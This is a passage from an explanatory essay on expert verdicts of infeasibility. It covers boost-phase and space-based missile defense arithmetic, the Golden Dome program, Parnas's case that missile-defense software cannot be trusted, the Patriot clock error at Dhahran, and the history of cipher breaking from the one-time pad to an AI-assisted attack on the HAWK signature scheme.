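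Telling warheads from decoys may still be possible. In 2012 a National Academies committee with access to secret data called it the most formidable problem in midcourse defense, but thought that a chain of high-frequency radars working with infrared sensors could do it much better. The Pentagon instead chose to improve the existing system piece by piece. Garwin himself invented a method for sensing whether a balloon contains a warhead, which he named "Puff, the Magic Dragon", and then invented a way to defeat it.

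### A few minutes to catch a rising missile

A defender could avoid the decoys by destroying the missile in its boost phase. Williams and Dahlgren (2022), who favor this approach, point out that even well-known critics of American missile defense have supported some form of boost-phase defense. The best example is Garwin, who in 1999 proposed launching large, very fast interceptors from cargo ships near North Korea.

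The American Physical Society's timetable shows why this is difficult. North Korea's Hwasong-15, an ICBM with liquid fuel, burns for 289 seconds:

1. After about 45 seconds, satellites detect the launch.
2. After about 65 seconds, computers know the missile's path well enough to aim an interceptor.
3. By about 260 seconds, the interceptor must hit, or the warhead could still reach some American city.

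That leaves 195 seconds. An interceptor that takes 50 seconds to reach 5 km a second covers 125 km while accelerating and another 725 km at full speed, or 850 km in all. It has to start from a ship or drone 100 to 200 km off the coast, out of reach of North Korean air defenses, and chase a missile flying away from it over China.

The Hwasong-18, which burns solid fuel, is far harder to intercept because its engines run for only about 170 seconds. The defender can fire 45 seconds after launch but must hit the missile within 145 seconds of launch, which leaves the same interceptor 100 seconds to fly and a range of only 375 km. For many launch sites, no safe position at sea is close enough.

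These figures assume that the interceptors fire almost automatically. If someone takes 30 seconds to check that the launch is real, each interceptor loses another 120 to 135 km of reach. Firing by mistake could be very serious, because the interceptors and their debris would fall on China or Russia.

### The error in the 2022 report

The society got part of this analysis wrong when it first published its report in February 2022. Garwin and Postol, the critic of the Patriot, had proposed in 2017 that drones carrying interceptors patrol near North Korea. The society's report rejected every boost-phase system based on land, at sea or in the air, finding such systems "unable to defend the entire continental United States" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft, 2022).

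Garwin and Postol checked the panel's calculations. In *Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean Hwasong-15 Launched Against the United States*, Garwin (2022) explains that the panel had labeled results for interceptors slower than 4 km a second as results for a 5 km a second interceptor. The lower speed shrinks the area from which an interceptor can reach the missile. In September 2022 the American Physical Society admitted errors that "downplayed the effectiveness of a novel plan", in the words of The New York Times' *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022). The society promised to republish the report once it was scientifically correct, and did so in 2025.

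The new version reverses the finding for the Hwasong-15. Drones with 5-km-a-second interceptors could defend the whole continental United States against it if they fire without delay and North Korean air defenses reach no more than 100 km out to sea. If those defenses reach 200 km, the drones could do this safely from only a very small area. With 4-km-a-second interceptors, they could protect the Midwest and the West Coast but not the Northeast.

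But North Korea had changed its missiles by then. In October 2022, Garwin wrote that North Korea had still not tested a solid-fuel ICBM, although a study by the society had judged 19 years before that it could have one within 15 years. North Korea flew one, the Hwasong-18, in April 2023. The revised report finds that the drones would have little or no ability to protect the whole country against that missile. So the correction mattered a good deal for the drone proposal but barely affected the verdict on national defense.

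The episode reflects both well and badly on the critics. Garwin, who found the error, was himself a critic of missile defense, and the society published the correction. But the error made the defense look worse than it was, and 13 experts and their reviewers had missed it. Garwin had also complained that the society's 2003 study said interceptors would have to be much faster than "those usually proposed", when he had proposed interceptors that fast four years before the study. The drones would still have some use now, because North Korea will probably keep its liquid-fuel missiles alongside the new ones.

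### How many interceptors to put in orbit

Interceptors in space can pass over any country, so a launch site's distance from the coast doesn't matter. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, and for nearly all of that time it is too far from any given launch site to intercept a missile.

An interceptor 530 km up moves on a sphere with a radius of 6,900 km. If it can reach anything within 600 km in the time available, it covers a disc with an area of about π × 600² on a sphere with an area of 4π × 6,900². The number of discs that add up to the whole sphere is

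N = 4 × (6,900/600)² ≈ 530.

About 530 interceptors therefore have to be in orbit to keep an average of one in range of any launch site. Engineers call this number the absentee ratio. If the interceptors were scattered at random, none would be in range about 37 percent of the time, so planners have to space them carefully and add more. They need fewer if they choose orbits that stay away from the poles.

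The number depends on the inverse square of the reach, so an attacker who halves the reach by building a faster-burning missile forces the defender to launch four times as many interceptors. The society's own estimates show this clearly:

| Attack | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| One missile, interceptors fire at once | 400 | 1,600 |
| One missile, 30 seconds to decide | 500 | 3,600 |
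| Ten missiles, interceptors fire at once | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Ten missiles, 30 seconds to decide | 5,500 | 36,000 |

These figures are minimums because they assume that every interceptor works and leave out Alaska and the northernmost cities. Stopping ten missiles takes ten times as many interceptors as stopping one only if the attacker launches them together. If the launches came more than 200 seconds apart, new interceptors would have moved into range each time, but an attacker has no reason to space them out.

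### What each extra missile costs the defender

The society estimates that 400 orbiting interceptors would cost $8 billion to $13 billion to build and launch, and that one more ICBM would cost about $20 million. A defender who has to add 400 interceptors for each additional Hwasong-15 would therefore spend 400 to 650 times as much as the attacker. The society also allows for time to decide and rounds the ratio to 1,000.

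But those costs come from a 2012 study, and the price of reaching orbit has fallen sharply since then. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) grant that cheap launches have removed some of the difficulties that Brilliant Pebbles faced. SpaceX has more than 10,000 Starlink communications satellites in orbit. In the 1980s, needing that many satellites would have been a good argument against a space-based defense.

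Cheap launches improve the ratio a lot, but not enough to pass Nitze's test. The society expects each interceptor and its supporting satellite to weigh about 0.6 tonnes, so 400 would weigh about 240 tonnes. Starlink's satellites and launches were projected to cost about $3 million a tonne. At that price, 400 interceptors would cost about $720 million, 36 times the price of the missile. Against the Hwasong-18, the ratio would be about 144.

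The $20 million is probably too low for a new missile with its warhead and launcher. If the true figure is $100 million, the ratios fall to about 7 and 29. But an interceptor is much more complicated than a communications satellite, and the society knows of no Pentagon program that has achieved savings like Starlink's. Lair and his co-authors also call the first launch "merely a down payment", because satellites in low orbits fall back to Earth and the defender has to keep replacing them.

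Their model, which they took from a 1990 paper by the SDI supporters Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, requires several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, depending on the missiles to be stopped. The upfront cost runs from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The result depends heavily on how long the enemy's missiles burn, which the enemy can change.

### The case for a limited defense

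The critics require a defense to be nearly perfect, and people who want less from one can reasonably reject that standard. A system that stops 70 of 100 warheads fails Wells's test but may save millions of lives. The Pentagon's 2022 Missile Defense Review set modest aims of this kind, such as making an attacker less certain of success and reducing the damage if deterrence fails. The American Physical Society's panel acknowledges such arguments but leaves them outside its study, so its verdict does not refute them.

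The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has argued for a defense against small attacks. Lamb and Grego, two physicists who led the society's study, take their examples in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) from the council's report.

- One missile that Russia, China or North Korea launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads.
- A limited strike by Russia or China, meant to intimidate, might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads.
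- North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 ICBMs with several warheads each.
- A rogue Russian submarine crew could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads.

Even the smallest of these would strain the present system. Firing four interceptors at each of ten warheads would use 40 of the system's 44, assuming there are no decoys. If each interceptor has the 55 percent success rate of past tests and failures are independent, four interceptors would stop a single warhead about 96 percent of the time. The chance of stopping all ten would be about 66 percent, which is still far better than having no defense.

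The critics reasonably reply that the size of an attack is not fixed. If a defense stops 70 percent of warheads, an enemy that wants 100 to arrive can launch 333. The attacker can also go around the defense. Russia has announced a nuclear-powered underwater drone and a cruise missile that can approach from any direction. China has been building hundreds of new missile silos. American missile defense is one likely motive for these programs, though it is hard to know how much either country would have built without it.

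This reply works best against Russia and China. It is weaker for North Korea, because the American economy is roughly a thousand times larger and the United States can afford to spend far more on interceptors than North Korea spends on missiles. At Starlink's price per tonne, the 16,000 interceptors needed for a salvo of ten Hwasong-18s would cost about $29 billion, a small part of one year's American defense budget. That price is wildly optimistic, and the system might still fail against missiles that maneuver or burn faster. But cost alone does not show that a shield against North Korea is infeasible.

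### Golden Dome

On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a shield against missiles of every kind from any country, including Russia and China. The program, now called Golden Dome, must include interceptors in orbit. In May, Trump said it would cost about $175 billion and would be working before the end of his term.

Lamb and Grego see "no prospect" of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack "for the foreseeable future". This verdict is less absolute than their title sounds, because it covers a specific task over a loosely defined period. They report that the program's leaders have said Golden Dome will first address a strike on American leaders or an attack by an emerging missile power such as North Korea. If that remains the goal, Golden Dome could achieve it without disproving the older verdict that a country cannot be shielded from a large nuclear attack.

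In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system like the one in the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The estimate assumed 7,800 orbiting interceptors, enough to engage ten missiles at once. That is 780 interceptors per missile, between the physicists' figures for the slow and fast North Korean missiles. A single Russian submarine carries more than ten missiles, so the system would not shield the country from a large attack.

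General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, replied that the office had estimated the cost of a different system from his. He may be right, but outsiders can't check because the design is largely secret. His system could be much cheaper if it has fewer interceptors in orbit, but then it could also stop fewer missiles at once, unless the interceptors are faster or longer-ranged than the office assumed.

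The program is moving quickly. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had committed most of the available money. SpaceX and Northrop Grumman finished ground tests that month, according to Mullick's *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美国“金穹”反导系统首次测试成功* (2026) reported that the companies had sent sensor data to their interceptors and checked the engines, and that Guetlein said they would next test their technology in space. The first large tests of the wider system checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

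A ground-based replacement for the Alaskan interceptors passed two tests after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). Each new interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, so it can attack several objects. Each will cost more than half a billion dollars, including development, so using them to destroy decoy balloons would be very expensive.

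None of these tests tried to hit a missile from orbit. Such a hit would refute only a component claim, as the 1984 collision over the Pacific did, though supporters would probably present it as a refutation of the critics. A fair test of the system claim would need many missiles launched together, with decoys, at a time the defenders did not know in advance.

Orbiting interceptors also have to meet Nitze's requirement that a defense survive an attack on itself. Out of thousands of satellites, an enemy would need to destroy only the few within reach of its launch site, and could then fire its missiles through the gap. Other satellites would take about 200 seconds to fill the gap, which is longer than the whole boost phase of a Hwasong-18. On December 5, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reported that China had tested a weapon fired from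 a satellite.

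## The verdict that missile-defense software could not be trusted

On June 28, 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on computing. He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons research. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that nobody could trust the missile-defense system's software, even if every sensor and weapon worked.

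He distrusted the software because it could not be tested, and wrote that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." In places he also said that such a system could not be built, but his reasons mostly support the weaker claim that it could not be trusted. Lin (1985), in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, said only that reliable software for the job "may be impossible".

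### Parnas's argument

An engineer who loads a bridge with 10 tonnes and then with 20 can be fairly sure how it will behave under 15, because a small change in load causes a small change in stress. Software testers cannot infer a program's behavior this way, because changing one input slightly can send the program down a completely different path. They also cannot try every path. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which would take about 40 trillion years to check at a billion per second.

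Programmers test a program, release it, and correct the mistakes that turn up in use. Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, and programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter.

He thought a missile shield would make this impossible. Its programmers could not write a trustworthy specification (a statement of what the program must do), because the Soviet Union would choose the warheads, decoys and tactics and could change them on the day of the attack. A realistic test would require a nuclear war. The software would have to work the first time, in a battle too short for anyone to find and fix an error.

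Engineers can write software that keeps running when parts of a system fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only where the failures were predictable, rare and independent of each other, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. A missile-defense system under attack would meet none of these conditions.

### Why he expected no help from better methods

In 1977 two Navy research centers asked Parnas to write a second version of an existing Navy program to show that academic methods worked. They expected this to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. He found that the methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them. He also found that they worked best for people who had built something similar before, and nobody had built anything like a missile shield.

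Program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, looked more promising. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, wrote in a draft reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that "no law of computer science" ruled it out for even the most complex programs. Parnas had not claimed such a law, but he said that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009 an Australian team finished a proof for a much larger program, the roughly 8,700-line operating system core seL4.

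His other objection to verification has held up better. A proof establishes only that the program does what the specification requires. If the specification misdescribes the enemy's decoys, a verified program can still shoot at them.

Parnas was harshest about the AI of his day, which mostly meant expert systems. Their builders interviewed human experts and turned the answers into rules, then added another rule whenever the program met a case it could not handle. Parnas thought this produced programs that nobody understood and that might fail at any time. He also questioned whether there were any experts who could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

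Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior American officers want AI in the new shield's command system. Most AI now learns from data rather than from experts' rules, which gets around the lack of experts. But a learning system needs examples, and nobody has recordings of a real Russian attack. Simulated examples depend on someone's guess about what Russia would do.

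Parnas said that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that. No one had built it by 2005, when the 20 years ended. But SDI had given up its original goal long before then, so this is weak evidence that he was right.

### The case for a decentralized design

The panel finished its work without him. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could be ready "within the next several years".

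The group agreed with Parnas more than this suggests. It thought several contractors' designs were unlikely to succeed because they needed software that was too sophisticated and could not be tested adequately. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an extra that would take less than five percent of the cost.

The group proposed dividing the shield into small battle groups of satellites that would mostly choose their own targets. With less coordination, two satellites would sometimes fire at the same missile, and simulations suggested that the shield would need about 20 percent more shots than with perfect coordination. But the software would be simpler, and engineers could test one battle group and infer how the rest would perform. The group pointed out that planners already reason this way about their own missiles. If 16 out of 20 test shots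 hit, they assume that about 80 percent of the force would, although nobody has ever fired the whole force.

This is a good answer to the objection about testing, as long as the battle groups fail independently. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if they all come from one shared flaw.

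The Eastport Study Group hoped to avoid shared flaws by having different companies write different software. The following year John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two American computer scientists, tested that idea on 27 programs that students, working separately, had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. An attacker makes the problem worse by finding a decoy that works and using it against every battle group.

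The group conceded that nobody could test the whole shield except in a war. It also wanted satellites to divide targets among themselves during the midcourse phase, and admitted that engineers would have to rely on simulation to test this coordination. A simulation can cover millions of battles, but only the kinds its programmers have thought of.

The two sides also judged the software against different goals. Parnas's standard was the complete shield Reagan had asked for. The group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect and wanted them to make a Soviet planner unsure that an attack would succeed. A software error that let a tenth of the warheads through would defeat Reagan's aim but perhaps not the group's.

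Both sides used the Space Shuttle as an example. Parnas mentioned a launch that was postponed because events in its computers happened in an unlucky order. The group replied that errors had delayed launches but had never affected the critical software for ascent and descent. Both were right, but a missile defense under attack could not wait for a software fix the way NASA can delay a launch.

### Paying for better software

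Twenty years later, Halpern (2005), who had been programming for nearly fifty years, argued in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense* that most software has errors because buyers will not pay to remove them. He guessed that a thoroughly debugged copy of Microsoft Word would cost nearly $2,000 instead of $200. He thought a government that wanted protection from nuclear attack would pay the extra cost and could have software that was "virtually perfect". He added that the calculations were familiar, because computers routinely predict the paths of spacecraft.

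Halpern was right about the calculations, as the interceptors' many hits have shown. But Parnas worried mainly about the enemy, and a probe bound for Saturn doesn't face one. Halpern answered that a country such as North Korea might not have good decoys for some years. That argument supports a much smaller shield than the one Parnas had criticized.

Spending money on testing can remove errors that testers know how to look for, but it cannot produce a correct description of a future attack. Halpern also wrote that a software system usually becomes dependable "once some real-world experience is acquired". Parnas would have agreed, but he objected that the shield would never get that experience.

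### The clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

When a Patriot radar detected a missile, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and processed echoes only from the range gate, a small region around that point. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

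In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, just as one third is in decimal. The computer cut it off after 23 binary digits, which made it too small by about one part in a million (2⁻²⁰). A hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, so the error by then was

360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.3433 seconds.

GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate:

| Hours running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
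|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The radar could no longer track a target once its range gate had shifted by half its width. This took about 20 hours of continuous operation, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

This explanation is incomplete, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel noticed. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the times of both pulses are too small by the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimeters. Skeel reports in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that programmers had written a more accurate time conversion while adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen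 places, but they had not put it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

The Army had two weeks' warning because Israeli crews recorded data from their Patriots. American commanders had decided against using recorders for fear of shutting the system down. On February 11 the Israeli data showed a shift of 20 percent after eight hours. Army officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries that long, and they did not work out when the radar would fail. They released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

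The soldiers might have died even if the battery had fired, because the Patriots of 1991 destroyed few Scuds, if any. Leaving a Patriot running for a day would also have exposed the error, and the Army later ran an endurance test. Dhahran is therefore a poor example of an untestable system, but it supports Parnas's argument about specifications. The designers had expected the Patriot to face slower aircraft in Europe and to run for only a few hours in one place. Once someone had noticed the problem, it took five days to release a correction and ten more to deliver it, whereas an ICBM arrives in half an hour.

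### Why physicists overlooked the software

Scientists had known since the 1950s that missile defense would need fast computers. Slayton's 2013 history, *Arguments that Count*, argues that the government's science advisers had no way to analyze the risks of computing, so they assessed the radars and missiles instead. Joseph Page's review of the book quotes one result, a statement by a presidential panel under Jerome Wiesner that Nike-Zeus, an early Army interceptor system, seemed "well designed from a data processing point of view".

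Computer specialists objected to missile defense in the late 1960s, but *Who Speaks for Science?*, Kanakia's report of a talk by Slayton, says their opponents easily dismissed this as pessimism. By 1985 computing had become an established science, and Parnas's resignation made the front page of *The New York Times*. Even then, Slayton finds in *Speaking as scientists*, computing professionals remained divided between theory and practice, while physicists reached some agreement by appealing to natural laws.

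Richard Garwin, a physicist and major critic of missile defense, ignored software because he expected the systems to fail for physical reasons. He asked why he should "waste" his time on it. This is sensible if the physical objections are certain to hold, since one fatal flaw is enough. But cheaper rocket launches have weakened one of those objections, the cost of putting interceptors in orbit, without weakening Parnas's argument about software.

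The lack of an agreed measure also weakens Parnas's own case. The calculation against the death ray showed a shortfall of a factor of 3,000, so anyone could see how large an error it would take to overturn the verdict. Parnas could give no such number, and argued instead from experience that nobody had ever put a large software system into service without extensive realistic testing. Readers had to decide how much that proved.

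### Repeated wars and a single attack

Regional defenses have had the practice that Parnas thought essential. Programmers changed the Patriot's software six times during the 1991 Gulf War alone. In Iraq in 2003, the Army reported that Patriots stopped all nine missiles that threatened defended sites. But *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, a Federation of American Scientists article by Slayton, reports that Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and an American Navy jet that spring, killing three airmen. Another battery prepared to fire at an American F-16, but the pilot fired first and destroyed the battery's radar. A Pentagon panel found that the software was bad at telling friend from foe and that the Army had trained crews to trust it.

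Parnas said that software becomes reliable through use and repair, and the Patriot's history fits his account well. The interceptors' successes since 2023 do not refute him, because he never said that missile-defense software could not work in battle.

His verdict on a national shield still stands, because nobody has launched the attack that would test it. The closest evidence, from regional defenses facing new kinds of attack, is mixed. Israel's defenses coped with Iran's first large salvo in 2024, but Ukraine's did much worse in 2025 after Russia apparently changed how its missiles flew.

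Golden Dome will need new connections between many sensors and weapons, and Parnas expected errors to multiply with the number of connections. The tests that DefenseScoop reported can find many of these errors, but the tests depend on realistic assumptions about the enemy. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, from the early 1990s, found that the Pentagon had sometimes tested software against inaccurate models and skipped tests of whole systems.

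Independent testers could at least question those assumptions. In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, Albon (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved against the Pentagon's independent test office in May 2025, partly because, her sources said, the office planned to oversee Golden Dome's testing.

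## The verdict that a cipher cannot be broken

Governments also rely on ciphers, which scramble a message to make reading it infeasible without the right key. Anyone who trusts a cipher is judging that no opponent can read the message without the key while its contents still matter. An opponent who breaks the cipher has every reason to keep quiet about it, so the government using it may not find out for decades, whereas Newcomb could learn from the newspapers that airplanes flew.

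Mathematicians have proved that the one-time pad cannot be broken. For nearly all other ciphers, experts argue only that breaking them would take too long with the best method they know.

### The one-time pad

Edgar Allan Poe, who considered himself a codebreaker, wrote that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve". He was wrong to judge an unbreakable cipher infeasible, and Martin Gardner's *A new kind of cipher*, a 1977 column in *Scientific American*, explains why.

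The key is a list of random numbers from 0 to 25, one for each letter of the message. The sender moves each letter forward in the alphabet by the matching number in the key, starting again at A after Z. With the key 24, 5, 12, the word SEA becomes QJM.

Trying every key would not help an enemy who intercepts QJM. The key 16, 1, 21 turns AIR into QJM too, and every other three-letter word also has exactly one key that produces QJM. Since all 17,576 keys were equally likely, the enemy learns nothing from QJM about which word the sender chose, however fast their computer is. The American mathematician Claude Shannon proved the general result in a secret wartime report and published it in 1949.

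The proof holds only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message, and never reused. Shannon also proved that every cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. A cipher that reuses a short key therefore cannot have perfect secrecy, and at best would take too long to break in practice.

Long keys are very inconvenient. Gardner quotes the historian David Kahn, who wrote that armies would have to distribute as much key as the total length of the messages they expected to send during a whole war. Governments therefore reserved one-time pads for their most secret traffic. When the Soviet spy Rudolf Abel was captured in New York in 1957, he had a pad the size of a postage stamp.

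### Venona

Suppose the sender uses the key 24, 5, 12 again, this time for the word AIR, which becomes YND. An enemy who subtracts YND from QJM, letter by letter, gets 18, 22, 9. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between the two messages. If the enemy guesses that the first word was SEA, the difference gives AIR for the second. In messages longer than three letters, a wrong guess usually gives nonsense, so the enemy can tell good guesses from bad ones.

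In early 1942, with German armies deep in the Soviet Union, the Soviet organization that printed one-time pads made duplicates of about 35,000 pages and sent them to different users. Two clerks could each follow every rule and still encipher their messages with the same key. American codebreakers began studying the traffic in 1943, in a project later named Venona, and soon found signs of the duplication. The work was slow because Soviet clerks first turned their words into numbers with a secret codebook, which the codebreakers also had to reconstruct.

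The codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages, out of hundreds of thousands. These messages helped expose Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked with Peierls in Birmingham and then on the bomb at Los Alamos. The codebreakers could read 49 percent of the 1944 messages between Soviet intelligence in New York and Moscow, but only 1.5 percent of those from 1945, as the duplicate pages ran out.

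Venona showed that Soviet messages were not safe, but it did not disprove Shannon's theorem, which covers only keys that are never reused. Graphene and inertial navigation surprised people who had applied a sound theorem where its conditions did not hold. The Soviet mistake was harder to notice because the cipher met the theorem's conditions as designed, until a printing plant duplicated pages of the key.

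### Enigma

Germany's Enigma machine used a short key that lasted a day. An electric current passed through three rotors, which turned as the operator typed, so the same letter came out differently each time. The operator picked the three rotors from a set of five and used ten cables to swap pairs of letters on a plugboard. There were 60 ways to choose and order the rotors, 17,576 starting positions, and about 150 trillion ways to connect the plugboard, for a total of 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. An enemy who tried a million settings a second would need five million years to try them all.

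That calculation is correct, but like the calculated limits on fission and the death ray, it covers only one mechanism, in this case trying every setting. Nobody broke Enigma that way. In December 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the rotors, using documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. German rules required operators to encipher the three-letter setting for each message twice, and Rejewski exploited the pattern this left.

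After Germany dropped that rule in 1940, British codebreakers relied on guessing part of a message, such as a stock phrase in a weather report. Enigma could never turn a letter into itself, so they could slide the guess along the intercepted message and discard every position where any letter of the guess matched the intercepted letter. For a 20-letter guess, this rules out about 54 percent of wrong positions (1 − (25/26)²⁰).

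Alan Turing's bombe, an electromechanical machine, then tested the rotor settings. For each setting, it assumed a single plugboard connection and traced the consequences through the guessed words. A wrong setting soon led to a contradiction, such as one letter connected to two others. The bombe therefore had to search only about a million rotor settings, without searching the 150 trillion plugboard arrangements. One machine took about 20 minutes to test all the starting positions for one of the 60 rotor arrangements.

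The German navy investigated several times after suspicious losses at sea, but its signals staff always concluded that the cipher was secure and blamed spies, radar or direction finding. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, was still uneasy and added a fourth rotor in February 1942, which shut the British out of the Atlantic U-boat traffic for about ten months. After the war, German cryptographers told Allied interrogators that they had known Enigma was breakable in principle but had not imagined that anyone would go to so much trouble. Bohr had also underestimated how much effort a country would put into separating uranium. By 1945 Britain had about 200 bombes, and it kept its success against Enigma secret until the 1970s.

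The Allies were overconfident too. For much of the same period, German naval codebreakers were reading the cipher the Allies used for their Atlantic convoys.

### The 40 quadrillion years

Gardner wrote his column to announce a cipher that did not require the two sides to share a secret key in advance. Computer scientists Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had devised it at MIT that year, and it became known as RSA.

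RSA relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy, while finding them again from the product is hard. With the primes 3 and 11, for example, the receiver publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send the message 4, the sender raises it to the third power to get 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets back 4 as the remainder. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can easily calculate the secret number 7, so the cipher is safe only if nobody can factor the published product.

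The MIT group offered $100 to anyone who could read a message enciphered with a 129-digit number. Rivest estimated that factoring a slightly smaller number, of 125 or 126 digits, would take about 40 quadrillion years with the best method then known. People often cite his estimate as if it applied to the 129-digit number. Gardner reported that the inventors had no proof that a faster method did not exist, but thought one extremely unlikely.

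On April 2, 1994, a team using about 1,600 computers around the world factored the number. The message read, "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage." In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, Atkins, Graff and colleagues also examined why the estimate had been so far off. Rivest had assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and take the remainder a billion times a second, but he could no longer remember how he had reached his figure. The method he most likely had in mind needs about 1.3 × 10³² of these multiplications, which would take 4 quadrillion years, a tenth of his estimate, so he may have miscounted a zero.

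Better mathematics accounted for the rest of the error. Older methods in effect searched for one of the two primes. The quadratic sieve, the method used in 1994, looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. For example, dividing 10² by 91 leaves a remainder of 9, or 3². So 91 divides 10² − 3², which is (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. For a large number such pairs are very rare, but the sieve builds them from millions of partial results that are much easier to find and that thousands of computers can collect separately.

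| Computer | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's imagined machine | Best of 1977 (125 digits) | 4 to 40 quadrillion years |
| Rivest's imagined machine | Elliptic curve method, devised in the 1980s | 2 months |
| Rivest's imagined machine | Quadratic sieve | perhaps less than a day |
| About 1,600 real computers, 1993–94 | Quadratic sieve | about 7 months |
| One typical minicomputer of 1977 | Quadratic sieve | about 5,000 years |

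Faster computers don't explain any of the gap between the estimate and the result, because Rivest had already assumed a machine faster than any available in 1994. The whole network was a few hundred times slower than his machine, according to figures from Atkins and colleagues. Faster computers still mattered in practice, because a single 1977 computer using the new method would have taken until about the year 7000 to finish.

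Rivest's estimate was roughly right for "the best algorithm known", the condition he had attached to it. The inventors' conclusion that the message would never be recovered did not follow, because someone could find a better algorithm. Atkins and colleagues were more careful. They warned that a rich organization could factor the 512-bit numbers (about 155 digits) then in common use within a few months, but declined to make a firm prediction because the 1977 one had turned out so badly. Other researchers factored a number of that size in 1999.

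RSA survived because its users chose longer numbers. Going from 129 digits to 155 adds very little work for the user, but Atkins and colleagues estimated that it makes factoring with the sieve about a hundred times harder. RSA-2048, a common standard today, uses numbers of 617 digits. The defender can therefore add security with much less effort than the attacker needs to overcome it, the reverse of the situation in missile defense. This advantage lasts only until someone finds a much better factoring method. Also in 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which uses quantum mechanics to do certain calculations far faster, could factor such numbers easily.

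### HAWK

Nobody has publicly shown a quantum computer large enough to do this. The American standards agency, NIST, has nevertheless adopted several "post-quantum" algorithms, based on mathematical problems that such a computer is not known to solve quickly. In 2022 it asked for more digital signature schemes, which prove who sent a message. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University and a mathematics institute in Amsterdam designed one candidate, HAWK, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

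On July 28, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, which had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. One researcher, not a specialist in this kind of cryptography, managed the work. The attack halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect anything.

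Doubling the key size would restore the old security, but HAWK's small size was much of its appeal, and its designers withdrew it the next day. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can check the result by running the code against the weaker version and seeing within hours whether it recovers the key.

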